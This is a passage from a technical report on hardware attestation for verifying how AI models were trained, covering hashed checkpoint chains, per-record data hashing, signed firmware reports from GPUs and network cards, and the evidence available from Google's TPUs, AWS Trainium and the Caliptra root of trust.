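E_i = H(E_(i−1) ‖ event ‖ settings ‖ data ‖ state)

Here E_(i−1) is the previous entry's hash, *event* describes what happened and at which training step, and *settings* is a hash of the current configuration. *Data* identifies the shards read since the last entry. *State* is a hash of the weights and the optimizer's state, the running averages that determine how the next update changes the weights. The service extends PCR 14 with E_i and requests a quote. A short run might produce these entries:

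| Entry | Event | What the entry adds | TPM reset count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Data root, settings, random starting weights | 41 |
| 1 | Checkpoint at step 1,000 | Shards read, saved state | 41 |
| 2 | Checkpoint at step 2,000 | Shards read, saved state | 41 |
| 3 | Restart after a hardware failure | State loaded from entry 2 | 42 |
| 4 | Checkpoint at step 3,000 | Shards read, saved state | 42 |
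| 5 | Return to step 2,000 with a new learning rate | New settings, state loaded from entry 2 | 42 |

The restart clears PCR 14, but entry 3 contains the hash of entry 2, which an earlier quote covers. The quotes also include the reset count. If it went from 42 to 44, the server would have started once without making an entry, and an auditor could ask what it was doing. Entry 5 keeps the thousand abandoned steps in the record, so the developer cannot quietly leave them out.

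Entries 3 and 5 record the state that the service loaded, which should match the state it saved. Without this check, someone could replace the checkpoint on disk while the server was down, and the altered weights would appear to have a clean history after the next entry. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies the same check to every training step. Each record contains fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after an update, and a hash of the data. The state after one update must match the state before the next.

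Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma first compress each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed, narrower matrix, and then hash the result. They prove that a change to the weights must involve many of them if it leaves the compressed matrix the same. Such a change is easier to catch by recomputing a few randomly chosen steps. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, their system took up to 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used up to 1.11 times as much memory.

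Liu and Sharma's practical version protects its signing key with obfuscated software instead of hardware. They assume that the developer controls the training program, its memory and its storage but cannot extract or imitate that software. This is a strong assumption about someone with full control of the server. A TPM would prevent the host from extracting the key, although software would still compute the fingerprints. TPM commands are slow, so signing each checkpoint is more practical than signing each step.

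A hash chain cannot stop a developer from making two versions of the history. The developer could copy the checkpoint in entry 2 to another cluster, continue with different data and later decide which branch to present. An outside party can limit this by storing each entry when it arrives and issuing a new nonce only for the latest one. The developer can still train a second branch in secret, but cannot substitute it for entries the outside party already holds.

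### The cost of hashing checkpoints

Hashing is fast if the cluster divides the work. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, one processor core needs 405 seconds to hash them. If 64 hosts each hash an equal share of 12.7 gigabytes, they finish in about 6 seconds.

An ordinary SHA-256 hash of one large file cannot be split across hosts, because SHA-256 processes the file in order from start to end. The hosts therefore hash separate pieces, and a server combines the 64 hashes in a hash tree. The TPM receives only the tree's 32-byte root, so its work does not grow with the model. But the server relies on hashes from other machines, and each of those machines needs its own evidence.

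If training stopped once an hour for hashing, hashing on the single core would add 11 percent to the running time, and hashing across the 64 hosts would add less than 0.2 percent. The cluster can avoid this delay by copying the checkpoint to ordinary memory and hashing the copy while training continues.

The optimizer's state is larger than the weights. For each weight, a common arrangement keeps a 4-byte copy and two 4-byte averages, which comes to 4,860 gigabytes for this model. Hashing it would take 40 minutes on one core or 38 seconds on 64 hosts. If the developer skips this hash, an altered optimizer state could steer the training after a restart without breaking the chain.

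### Hashing each record as the program reads it

Checking a whole shard before use leaves time for someone to change a record before the program reads it. Many training programs increase this risk by memory-mapping the dataset, so the operating system fetches each record from disk only when the program asks for it. PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, hashes each record as it is read.

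PAL\*M's multiset hash works for any reading order because it multiplies the records' hashes together:

MSH = h(b₁) × h(b₂) × … × h(bₙ) mod *q*

Each *b* is a record joined to its index in the dataset, *h* turns it into a large number, and *q* is a 2,048-bit prime. "Mod *q*" means keeping the remainder after division by *q*. For example, if *q* were 97 and three records hashed to 5, 12 and 20, the product would be 1,200 and the remainder 36. Multiplying the hashes in a different order would also give 36. Replacing the third record with one that hashes to 21 would change the remainder to 96. With the real prime, finding a false set of records that gives the same remainder is infeasible.

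Including the index also reveals when the storage system returns the wrong record. If the program requests record 7 and receives record 12, PAL\*M hashes the contents of record 12 with the index 7, and the final value is wrong. But the final value does not show the order in which the program requested the records, which can affect the model. A verifier who wants to check the order needs the random seed that determined it, which should be recorded with the settings.

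Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the cost inside a confidential virtual machine. Their percentages express the extra time as a share of the total. The last column below instead compares it with the same job without PAL\*M's measurements, which gives somewhat higher figures:

| Job with the dataset on disk | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
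| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Preparing 1/100 of the BookCorpus dataset | 3.9 min | 6.3 min | 60% |
| Calculating statistics on all of BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |

Hashing one record took between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds whatever the job. Training GPT-2 took 43 milliseconds per record and fine-tuning Llama took 311, so hashing made little difference. But calculating statistics took less than 4 milliseconds per record, so hashing took up a large share of the time. A variant based on elliptic curves cut the hashing time by 47 percent, but its timing can reveal information about the records, so it is suitable only for public data.

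The method should remain practical for much larger runs. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, split into records of 8,192 tokens, has about 1.8 billion records. At 2.4 milliseconds each, hashing them takes roughly 1,200 hours on one core, or 19 hours if 64 hosts share the work, which is a small fraction of a run lasting several months.

Hashing takes even less time when the dataset fits in memory. PAL\*M hashes such a dataset once, while loading it, which added about three seconds to the GPT-2 run of nearly seven hours. However, the dataset then took up 2.74 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.04 when it stayed on disk.

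PAL\*M's multiset hash applies only if the program reads every record exactly once. Large runs often repeat some sources and leave part of others unread. The hash can account for repeats, but the verifier would need to know how many times each record should appear. For runs that read only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a hash tree, which requires a short series of hashes for each record.

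An auditor may have only an ordinary hash of the dataset. PAL\*M can compute both kinds of hash from the same data and sign them together. This took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus. At that rate, the full dataset would take more than nine hours, but the developer has to do it only once.

PAL\*M could run in a locked image on an A100 server and put its results in a PCR, but the evidence would be weaker. Its design assumes Intel TDX and an H100 in confidential mode, which stop the host from changing a record after PAL\*M has hashed it. On the A100 server, someone who controls the hypervisor could replace the record in memory before the GPU used it, or change the weights in the GPU's own memory. The risk would be greatest for a dataset that is hashed only once in memory, because an attacker could alter the data at any time during the rest of the run. The verifier would also have no signed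 report from the GPU, and the developer would lose the protection that keeps the data and weights secret from the host.

The multiset hash would still expose records changed in storage, so it would help against an intruder who had broken into the storage system, and against the developer's own administrator if the image kept that person out. It would offer little protection against a cloud operator or an owner with physical access. Like a TPM, Intel's hardware signs the hashes that PAL\*M submits and does not monitor the training itself. Its advantage over a TPM is that it isolates PAL\*M while the job runs.

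## Firmware evidence from GPUs and network cards

Measured boot usually misses the firmware that GPUs and network cards run on their own processors. Altered firmware in a network card could therefore change training data on its way into a GPU, even after the training service has hashed it, and every PCR would stay the same.

Many newer devices have their own root of trust, either in the main chip or in a separate chip beside it. The root of trust measures the device's firmware and signs the measurements with a private key that the host cannot read. Other parties request the signed measurements through SPDM, a protocol that GPUs also use when they set up confidential mode.

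### How a device reports its firmware

In an SPDM exchange, a requester sends commands and the device responds. The requester is often the server's BMC. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) lists the commands that NVIDIA's devices accept under version 1.1 of the protocol. A full exchange has five steps:

1. **Version.** The requester asks which versions of SPDM the device supports.
2. **Capabilities and algorithms.** The two sides agree on what the device can do and which algorithms to use. NVIDIA's devices use SHA-384 for hashes and an elliptic-curve method, ECDSA P-384, for signatures.
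3. **Certificates.** The device sends hashes of its certificate chains, so a requester that already has a chain can skip the download. Otherwise the requester fetches the chain.
4. **Challenge.** The requester sends a nonce, and the device signs it together with the earlier messages. The signature proves that the device holds the private key. It also exposes anyone in between who altered the negotiation.
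5. **Measurements.** The requester sends another nonce, and the device returns a numbered list of measurements with a signature.

The signature in the last step is

σ = Sign(*sk*, request ‖ response)

where the request contains the nonce, the response contains the measurements, and *sk* is the device's private key. A TPM quote has a single hash for all the selected registers, but an SPDM response lists each measurement separately, so the verifier has no event log to replay.

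SPDM does not require devices to sign their measurements. A device that can only list them reports a measurement capability of 1, and a device that can also sign them reports 2, as NVIDIA's devices do. An unsigned list may be enough for a BMC with a direct connection to the device, but an outside verifier could not tell whether the BMC had forged it.

### Checking a GB200 switch tray through its BMC

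The GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack exchange data through switch trays. Each tray has two NVSwitch chips, a BMC and a processor that runs the switch's operating system. It contains no GPUs, but the results that GPUs share at every training step pass through it. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes evidence from six sources in each tray:

| What the evidence covers | What signs it | Route to the verifier |
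|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | BMC's root of trust | BMC or switch operating system |
| Configuration of the FPGA, a reprogrammable chip | FPGA's root of trust | BMC or switch operating system |
| UEFI firmware of the tray's processor | Processor firmware's root of trust | BMC or switch operating system |
| NVSwitch firmware | One root of trust for each of the two chips | BMC or switch operating system |
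| Boot loaders and some UEFI settings | TPM | Switch operating system only |

Each of the five SPDM roots of trust is a separate chip. It measures two stored copies of its component's firmware and two of its own, so the evidence also covers a backup copy that is not running.

An outside verifier does not exchange SPDM messages with these chips. The BMC does that inside the tray and offers the results through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. To check an NVSwitch, the verifier goes through these steps:

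1. It logs in to the BMC over a dedicated network port and retrieves the list of five components.
2. It downloads the certificate chain for the NVSwitch's root of trust.
3. It requests signed measurements, supplying a nonce, the number of the certificate slot (0, which holds NVIDIA's chain) and a code that selects all measurements.
4. The BMC starts collecting them and returns the address of a task, which the verifier checks until the task is complete.
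5. The verifier downloads the signed measurements, checks the signature, certificates and nonce, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

The BMC can block or delay a request, but it cannot alter the measurements without invalidating the signature. If the user of the switch's command-line tool doesn't supply a nonce, the BMC generates one. An outsider should always choose the nonce, because otherwise the developer could present a report from before a firmware change. With that precaution, the developer's administrator can run the commands, and the outsider needs no login.

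This arrangement also helps detect a replaced first block of firmware. The replacement can send the TPM the original block's hash, which makes PCR 0 look correct. On the switch tray, a separate chip hashes the stored UEFI firmware, so the SPDM report should still reveal the replacement. A verifier should therefore check both PCR 0 and the SPDM report.

The evidence about the switch's operating system is weaker because NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* lists no reference value for PCR 4, which covers the boot loaders and kernel. A verifier could compare PCR 4 across trays with the same software version, though a match would show only that the trays were consistent with each other.

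A rack has nine of these trays, so checking all its switches takes 45 SPDM reports and nine TPM quotes. Some mismatches will be harmless. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains that one reference file covers both NVSwitches in a tray because they should run the same firmware, but that their firmware can differ briefly during an update.

### Network cards

NVIDIA supports SPDM attestation on its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards and on BlueField-3, one of its data processing units (DPUs). NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* shows how much detail one card can provide:

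| Measurement | Published reference value |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the security controller's and network firmware | Yes |
| Hashes of firmware settings from NVIDIA and the equipment maker | Yes |
| Firmware versions and security versions | Yes |
| Hash of the hardware configuration | Yes |
| Hash of the individual unit's hardware configuration | No |
| Status of debug tokens | Yes, all zeros |
| Oldest security versions that the card accepts | No |

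Debug tokens unlock functions for customer support or special debugging firmware. For each type of token, one bit shows whether it is in use and another shows whether anyone has applied it since the last reset. An administrator who applied a token and then removed it would still fail the check, but a reset clears the record, so the verifier needs a report from before the reset. Older versions of the measurement list reserve this field, so they contain no information about debug tokens.

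Coverage differs slightly between generations. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* has no reference value for the general hardware configuration, although the card still reports its hash. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* directs ConnectX-7 users to the firmware download page for the reference files. An auditor can download them without the developer's help, which is rarely possible for a server's main firmware.

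BlueField-3 ties its signing key to the firmware it booted. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain in which NVIDIA installs one certificate in write-protected memory at the factory and the card creates two more at each startup. One contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first firmware that can change. The other contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards, and the private key for this certificate signs the SPDM measurements.

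BlueField-3 follows DICE, a Trusted Computing Group method in which each startup stage combines its own secret with a hash of the next stage's code to derive that stage's secret. Different firmware therefore gets a different key and cannot sign as the approved version. Owners can add their own certificate chains to the card, so an outside verifier should insist on slot 0, because a certificate issued by the developer would not show that the card was genuine.

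DPU evidence is particularly important in clusters that use NVIDIA's Infra Controller. According to NVIDIA, the controller relies on DPUs to isolate customers from each other. NVIDIA's DPUs have no TPM, so every host could pass the controller's measured boot check while a DPU ran altered firmware.

A verifier can use SPDM to check the DPUs separately. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, BlueField's own BMC provides one set of measurements for the card's Arm processors and network components and another for the BMC itself. A verifier who requests only one set would miss part of the card. The BMC also adds an entry to its event log whenever someone requests measurements.

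### GPU reports with confidential mode off

NVIDIA first offered GPU attestation as part of confidential mode but now provides it separately for newer GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to Corelib, this software library collects evidence "outside of Confidential Computing (CC) mode" by communicating with the GPU's firmware through SPDM. Blackwell is the only GPU generation the *Introduction* lists.

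A single command collects the evidence and requires root access to the host. The output contains the GPU's signed report, its certificate chain and the nonce. NVIDIA's *Getting Started* recommends always supplying a nonce in production. The developer's administrator will usually run the command, but cannot change the report without invalidating the GPU's signature.

NVIDIA also offers this check as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that became generally available in 2026. An open-source agent on each server collects the GPU's evidence and sends it to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares it with reference values that NVIDIA creates when it builds the GPU's firmware and returns a pass or fail. NVIDIA runs these checks daily or on demand for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA's *DEB Installation* confirms that the checks apply to systems with confidential mode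 off.

| GPU generation | Signed report in confidential mode | Signed report with the mode off |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | Only in a private trial | No |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Not through Fleet Intelligence or Corelib |
| Blackwell (B200) | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes, through Fleet Intelligence |

NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about other ways to get a report from Hopper. The overview of NVIDIA's attestation software lists NVML, the company's ordinary GPU management library, as a source of evidence outside confidential mode, but doesn't name the GPUs that support this. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the command-line version says that NVML is for confidential mode and Corelib is for use when that mode is off. Since Fleet Intelligence explicitly excludes Hopper from attestation, a verifier should not assume that an H100 can produce a report with confidential mode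 off.

An operator could start the H100s in confidential mode, collect their reports and then restart the GPUs in ordinary mode for training. Those reports would be evidence about the earlier startup, so the verifier would have to assume that nobody changed the firmware in between.

Fleet Intelligence can monitor more GPU models than it can attest. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 1.4 added the A100, but an A100 that appears healthy on the dashboard does not necessarily have genuine firmware. The service also collects utilisation and power figures, which could help check how much compute a run used. However, in NVIDIA's description, the GPU signs only its firmware measurements. The utilisation and power figures pass through software on the host, where an administrator could falsify them.

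Version 1.5 added inventory reports as PDF files digitally signed by NVIDIA. NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence reports can include the GPUs' current integrity status, so a signed report could be convenient evidence for an auditor. The signature would prevent the developer from editing the file undetected, but the developer still decides what it covers, so a report that shows no problems could leave out half the cluster. The service is optional, and hardware owners choose which machines to enrol. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* also shows that users can limit a report by date, location, machine group or tag.

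Daily checks also leave gaps, because a GPU could run different firmware between two passing checks if someone restored the approved version before the second one. An auditor who sends nonces at unpredictable times and receives the signed reports directly would get stronger evidence than a daily pass-or-fail result.

### AMD's equivalent

AMD's MI350 series has comparable security features but less public guidance on using them as evidence. AMD's brochure lists secure boot and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which verifies that a GPU is genuine. The brochure does not give a procedure for collecting the evidence or a source of reference values. An auditor of an AMD cluster would have to get both from AMD and find out whether they work outside a confidential virtual machine.

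AMD does document SPDM for the MA35D, a video processing card. *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022, lists ten firmware images that the card can measure. But the card reports a measurement capability of 1, which means it does not sign the measurements. It also rejects the code that NVIDIA's devices accept as a request for all measurements. A verifier therefore cannot assume that all devices that support SPDM provide the same evidence, even if they come from one company.

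### What a GPU report covers

In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a reply lists three things that a GPU measures and signs:

- fuses, which are permanent settings in the chip,
- the VBIOS, the firmware stored in the GPU's flash memory,
- more firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU's small internal processors.

Legitimate maintenance can change these measurements. On some Hopper GPUs, a repair process permanently disables faulty memory channels by setting fuses. NVIDIA warns that drivers before version r550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so a genuine GPU can fail attestation after the repair. An auditor should check the driver version before treating such a failure as tampering.

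The verifier's results, described in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, show whether the nonce matched, whether the GPU's certificates were valid and unrevoked, and whether the measurements matched the reference values. They also include the GPU's model, unique identifier and firmware version, and whether secure boot and debugging functions were on. The identifier lets an auditor recognise the same GPU in later reports, but it does not show which server contains it.

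All of this depends on NVIDIA, which issues the device certificates and supplies the reference values. Running the verification software independently does not remove that dependence, because a local verifier still gets reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, according to Intel's documentation for its own attestation service. For a regulator, NVIDIA's reference values are much better than the developer's, but an outsider cannot easily check them. The user who started the forum thread asked how to reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, and the reply offered no method.

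### The kernel driver gap

The same user had found a gap by accident while working with a Hopper GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA's verifier checks VBIOS and "driver" measurements, and the user assumed that the driver measurements included hashes of NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the Linux kernel. But when the user compiled and loaded a modified module, verification still passed.

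According to the reply, the "driver" measurements are of the firmware that the module loads onto the GPU. The module itself runs on the host's processor, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check it directly. The user concluded that the host would have to verify the module, for example with IMA or dm-verity. The gap therefore remains even with confidential mode on, unless the verifier also checks the software in the virtual machine.

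| Part of the job | In the GPU's report | Other evidence from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses, VBIOS and firmware on the GPU | Yes | None from the TPM |
| NVIDIA's kernel module | No | IMA or a locked image |
| CUDA libraries and training program | No | IMA or a locked image |
| Programs compiled for the GPU during the run | No | At most a saved file |
| Weights and data in GPU memory | No | Hashes that the training service takes before or after use |

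The kernel module manages an ordinary GPU's memory and sets up the channels through which programs send the GPU work. A modified module could copy the weights out, or overwrite some of them between two training steps, while the GPU continued to run genuine firmware. The GPU's next report would still match every reference value.

A dishonest developer may not need to modify the driver. Suppose the developer trains a model on licensed books in the morning and pirated books in the afternoon, using the same B200. Reports from the two sessions would contain the same firmware measurements, because the GPU doesn't measure the training program or the data. The developer could also carry out any number of undeclared runs on genuine firmware.

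GPU and network card reports therefore extend the first of the eight claims, that named machines started named software, to those devices. They are most useful for detecting altered firmware left by an intruder, a previous customer or a supplier. The GPU does not sign a record of the programs it ran, so a verifier has to infer what a developer ran on it by combining the GPU's report with evidence that the host started an approved kernel module and training program.

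## Evidence from TPUs, Trainium and chips with Caliptra

A Blackwell GPU signs its own firmware measurements, and an auditor can compare them with reference values from NVIDIA. A developer who trains on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium may have no comparable evidence to give an auditor. For each of these chips, an auditor needs to know what Google or Amazon measures, who signs the result, and whether outsiders can see and check the evidence. Outside access is usually the hardest of these to get.

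### How Titan controls startup

Google puts a security chip of its own design, called Titan, on its servers, network equipment and other data centre hardware. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* explains that Titan can protect a server's main processor, a BMC or a machine learning accelerator. It sits between that processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's startup firmware. Startup has five steps:

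1. Titan holds the processor in reset while it runs code from its own permanent memory and tests that memory for tampering.
2. It checks the signature on its own firmware, mixes that firmware's identity into its keys and loads it.
3. It reads the processor's startup firmware and checks the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, Titan lets the processor read the flash memory and releases it from reset.
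5. The processor starts. It can measure later startup programs and send the hashes to Titan.

In ordinary measured boot, an attacker who replaces the first block of firmware can make the replacement send the TPM the original's hash. Titan prevents this by reading the firmware directly before the processor runs any instructions. For the later programs in step 5, Titan relies on what the processor reports, as a TPM does.

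Each Titan chip gets its identity in a locked, fully automated room at the factory. The new chip generates a secret and burns it into its fuses. Another Titan chip, called the Scribe, signs a record of the new chip's public key, and Google stores the record in a registry. When a machine joins Google's network, Google's systems look up the key there. An outside auditor would need access to the registry, or a certificate from Google, to know that a signature came from a real Titan.

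### The extension to TPUs

Titan is part of a wider set of protections called Titanium, which also includes custom motherboards and processors that encrypt data on its way to disks and networks. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, the reason for moving some of these protections inside the main chips is that an attacker with physical access can tamper with the slow connection between a separate security chip and the flash memory, but has much more trouble reaching a root of trust on the same silicon as the main chip.

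Google extended Titanium to TPUs with Trillium, the sixth generation, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). Trillium and its successor, Ironwood, are generally available. Google made the change for its own service, and its account describes no way for a cloud customer to request signed measurements from a TPU.

### Private AI Compute

That service is Private AI Compute, which Google announced in November 2025. It lets phones send sensitive requests to Gemini models in Google's data centres, and it is the best documented case of attestation on TPUs. Although it only runs finished models, it gives some idea of what an auditor could expect from a TPU training cluster, which would need the same kind of evidence.

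A request passes from the phone to a frontend server, then to a group of servers that choose where to run it, and then to a model server with TPUs. The frontend server and the servers that route the request run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The model servers use what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, whose protections it describes as comparable to those of a confidential virtual machine. The platform has no shell access, so administrators cannot log in and run commands.

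Two servers exchange user data only after checking each other's credentials. Google issues credentials to a machine only if its attestation matches Google's internal reference values. The attestation covers everything from the first changeable firmware to the operating system, and it relies on keys that Google ties to Titan at the factory. For the TPU platform, Google therefore makes the chip, certifies the signing keys, chooses the reference values and checks the attestation.

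Google publishes the hash of each server program in a public ledger before the program handles any requests. If Google later shows an auditor a program, the auditor can confirm that its hash was in the ledger on the relevant date. This makes it harder for Google to deny that it had approved a particular version. But a hash does not reveal what a program does, and a ledger entry is not evidence that any server ran the program. Only the attestation records could link an entry to a running server, and Google does not give those to outsiders.

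Training would also require changes to the design. Private AI Compute discards a user's data at the end of the session and blocks outgoing data by default, but a training job has to save checkpoints, reload them after failures and eventually release the finished weights. Google would have to add a channel for those files to leave, and an auditor would have to examine that channel.

### What NCC Group reviewed

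Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service. The public summary by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, accounts for 100 days of work by ten consultants:

| Work | Days | Did it include the TPU platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the overall architecture | 21 | Yes |
| Encryption and attestation between servers | 20 | Not as a component of its own |
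| Frontend server, ledger, network relay and outgoing connections | 44 | Not as a component of its own |
| Public summary | 15 | No new testing |

The consultants assessed how the TPU platform fits into the design but did not list its hardware or firmware among the components they examined in detail. The review is therefore good evidence that the design makes sense, but weak evidence that the TPU platform works as Google describes.

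Some of the consultants' other checks depended on Google's cooperation. They wanted to confirm that a crashing program would not leave behind a copy of its memory, which could contain private data. They did not have permission to look at the internal systems, so Google shared a screen, crashed three programs, including the model server, and showed that no copy appeared. The consultants also read the rules that limit administrators' commands and found them appropriate, but they did not analyse how Google enforces them.

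The paper's description of the trust chain matters most for an outside verifier. The phone encrypts its request with a public key that comes with its software. Google's key storage service holds the private key and uses it only for a server with a valid authorisation token. Borg Prime, the system that manages all the programs on Google's network, checks the server's attestation before issuing the token. The phone therefore relies on Google to check the hardware evidence properly.

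Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives strong protection against a rogue administrator. A single insider would have to defeat Borg Prime, the key storage service or the TPU hardware, each of which has its own safeguards. But Google as an organisation could make Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to an altered server. The consultants regard this power as unavoidable, because a chip's designer can always build in a hidden way to leak the data it processes. Known methods for computing on data while keeping it hidden from the hardware are far too slow for modern AI models.

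This reasoning explains why a customer has to trust Google with secrets, which is the last of the eight claims, and it also applies to training. A regulator checking whether Google trained Gemini as described has to treat Google as a possible adversary, and the review explicitly says the system does not protect against that adversary. The same fraudulent token that could expose user data could also authorise an undeclared training program. The difference is that another party can in principle check a false training record by repeating parts of the computation on different hardware, whereas a leak may leave no trace.

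### Has outside inspection arrived?

In November 2025, Google promised that future releases would let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server. The experts could then confirm that the evidence includes only programs that Google had approved for the service and opened to inspection. There appears to be no public sign that this has started. Until it does, the ledger and the NCC Group review are the main evidence available to outsiders.

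Google already supports more openness for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which also answers requests from phones. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, June 2026) describes how the service would run on Google Cloud, using Intel's confidential virtual machines, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, the Titan chip and open-source host software that Apple and Google developed together. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the programs and to give security researchers access to live servers in a research mode, whereas Google's ledger contains only hashes. So Google's secrecy about its TPU evidence is at least partly a choice, although Apple's service doesn't use TPUs.

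Google's ordinary cloud customers are in a similar position. Lugani and Narjala also announced that Confidential Space, Google's system for sharing sensitive data between companies, supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, and that Intel's attestation service can now check workloads running in it. Customers who use Intel's service do not have to rely on Google's own verification. The announcement covers fine-tuning as well as inference, but none of it applies to TPUs.

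This may change with the TPU 8tx, which Google announced on 9 November 2026. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* calls it Google's first confidential TPU and reports that it combines the silicon of the TPU 8t, Google's new training chip, with AMD host processors. In mid-November, Google Cloud's product page *Tensor Processing Units* listed the 8tx as "Coming soon" and recommended it for confidential inference and small-scale training. For large training runs, the page recommends the TPU 8t, which comes in groups of 9,600 chips, and mentions no confidential mode for it.

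The product page also doesn't specify what the 8tx signs. If only the AMD processor produces a report, the evidence will cover the host's software but not the TPU's firmware, which the customer will have to trust. An auditor should ask Google whether the TPU has its own signing key and where to find reference values for its firmware.

TPU customers other than Google could benefit most from such evidence. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that nearly 100 customers use TPUs, including frontier AI labs. If one of these labs makes a claim about its training, Google, as a separate company, can vouch for the machines, although it may also be the lab's competitor or investor. Google has also begun to let customers install TPUs in their own data centres, where they have physical access to the hardware and Google's guards and cameras no longer protect it.

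### What AWS attests about a Trainium server

An outsider can check Amazon's evidence with little help from Amazon, but it covers less of the machine. Trainium2 instances, unlike first-generation Trainium instances, can use NitroTPM and an attestable image. If the image contains the training program, the Trainium driver and the compiler that translates models into code for the chip, the signed attestation document covers all three.

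The Nitro hypervisor signs the document, and the Trainium chip contributes nothing to it. Amazon appears to have published no primary documentation of a firmware report signed by a Trainium chip, reference values for such firmware, or any attestation of the links between chips. Trainium may well have strong internal protections, but an outsider can't use them as evidence without public documentation.

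Suppose AWS updated the firmware on its Trainium chips halfway through a three-month run. The developer's attestation documents from before and after the update could have identical PCR values. If the new firmware handled some arithmetic differently, or had a flaw that exposed the weights, the documents would not show it. An auditor would have to ask AWS when it updated the firmware, which versions the chips ran, and whether software inside a customer's instance can change the firmware.

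| Question | TPUs in Private AI Compute | Trainium2 instance with an attestable image |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company measure? | Server software from the first changeable firmware to the operating system, and approved programs | The customer's disk image |
| Who vouches for the evidence? | Google, through keys tied to Titan | Amazon, through the Nitro hypervisor |
| What can an outsider check? | Hashes in a ledger and a summary of a review | The signed document, against values calculated from the image |
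| Does the accelerator sign a public firmware report? | No such report documented | No such report documented |

The Trainium evidence is more useful today for a verifier who suspects the developer but trusts the cloud company. If the image is strict enough, the evidence supports the first two claims, about the startup software and the training program.

### How Caliptra measures and signs

Each company has so far built its own root of trust, so auditors must learn a different system for every chip. Caliptra, an open-source design for a small security block, is meant to standardise the core of the root of trust. Manufacturers can build it into a processor, GPU, network card or other data centre chip. The specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry group for open chip designs, reached version 2.0 in July 2025.

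The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, roughly 0.03 percent of the area of an H100. It starts and creates its keys in less than 200 milliseconds at 400 megahertz, then is mostly idle until another part of the chip sends it a request. So neither its size nor its startup time is much of a reason to leave it out.

In the simpler of its two modes, the chip's own startup code does most of the measuring:

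1. When the chip powers on, Caliptra is one of the first parts to start. Its hardware decrypts a secret stored in the chip's fuses, derives the chip's identity from it and clears the decrypted copy.
2. Caliptra's permanent code checks the signature on Caliptra's firmware, measures that firmware and runs it.
3. The chip's startup code measures each further piece of firmware and sends the measurement to Caliptra before running it.
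4. Caliptra stores the measurements and signs them on request. The chip can send the signed measurements to a verifier through SPDM.

The chip may need to load some code before Caliptra's firmware is ready. Caliptra's permanent code can hold up to eight measurements during this time. If there are more, the chip must turn off attestation until the next full restart, so that it never signs an incomplete record.

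As with a TPM, the third step depends on the chip's startup code to report measurements accurately. The first stage of that code is permanent, so an attacker cannot replace it with a software update, but a flaw in any later stage could lead to false measurements of whatever follows. In the other mode, new in version 2.0, Caliptra itself checks and measures the firmware for the chip's management controller, which then requests Caliptra's authorisation for the remaining firmware.

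### Keys that depend on the firmware

Caliptra creates its keys with DICE, the method that NVIDIA's BlueField-3 also uses. In simplified form, the chip calculates

S₁ = f(S₀, H(first firmware) ‖ security state)

S₂ = f(S₁, H(runtime firmware))

S₀ comes from the secret in the fuses, H is a hash, and *f* is a keyed hash that nobody can run backwards. Caliptra derives a signing key from each secret. The security state includes whether anyone has unlocked the chip's debugging functions. The first firmware starts Caliptra's runtime firmware, which handles requests after startup.

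The toy hash from measured boot can stand in for *f*, leaving out the security state. It joins two two-digit numbers, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the approved first firmware has the hash 41 and the runtime firmware has the hash 17:

| Chip and firmware | S₀ | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A, approved firmware | 23 | 13 | 56 |
| Chip A, first firmware altered to 42 | 23 | 14 | 59 |
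| Chip B, approved firmware | 24 | 16 | 65 |

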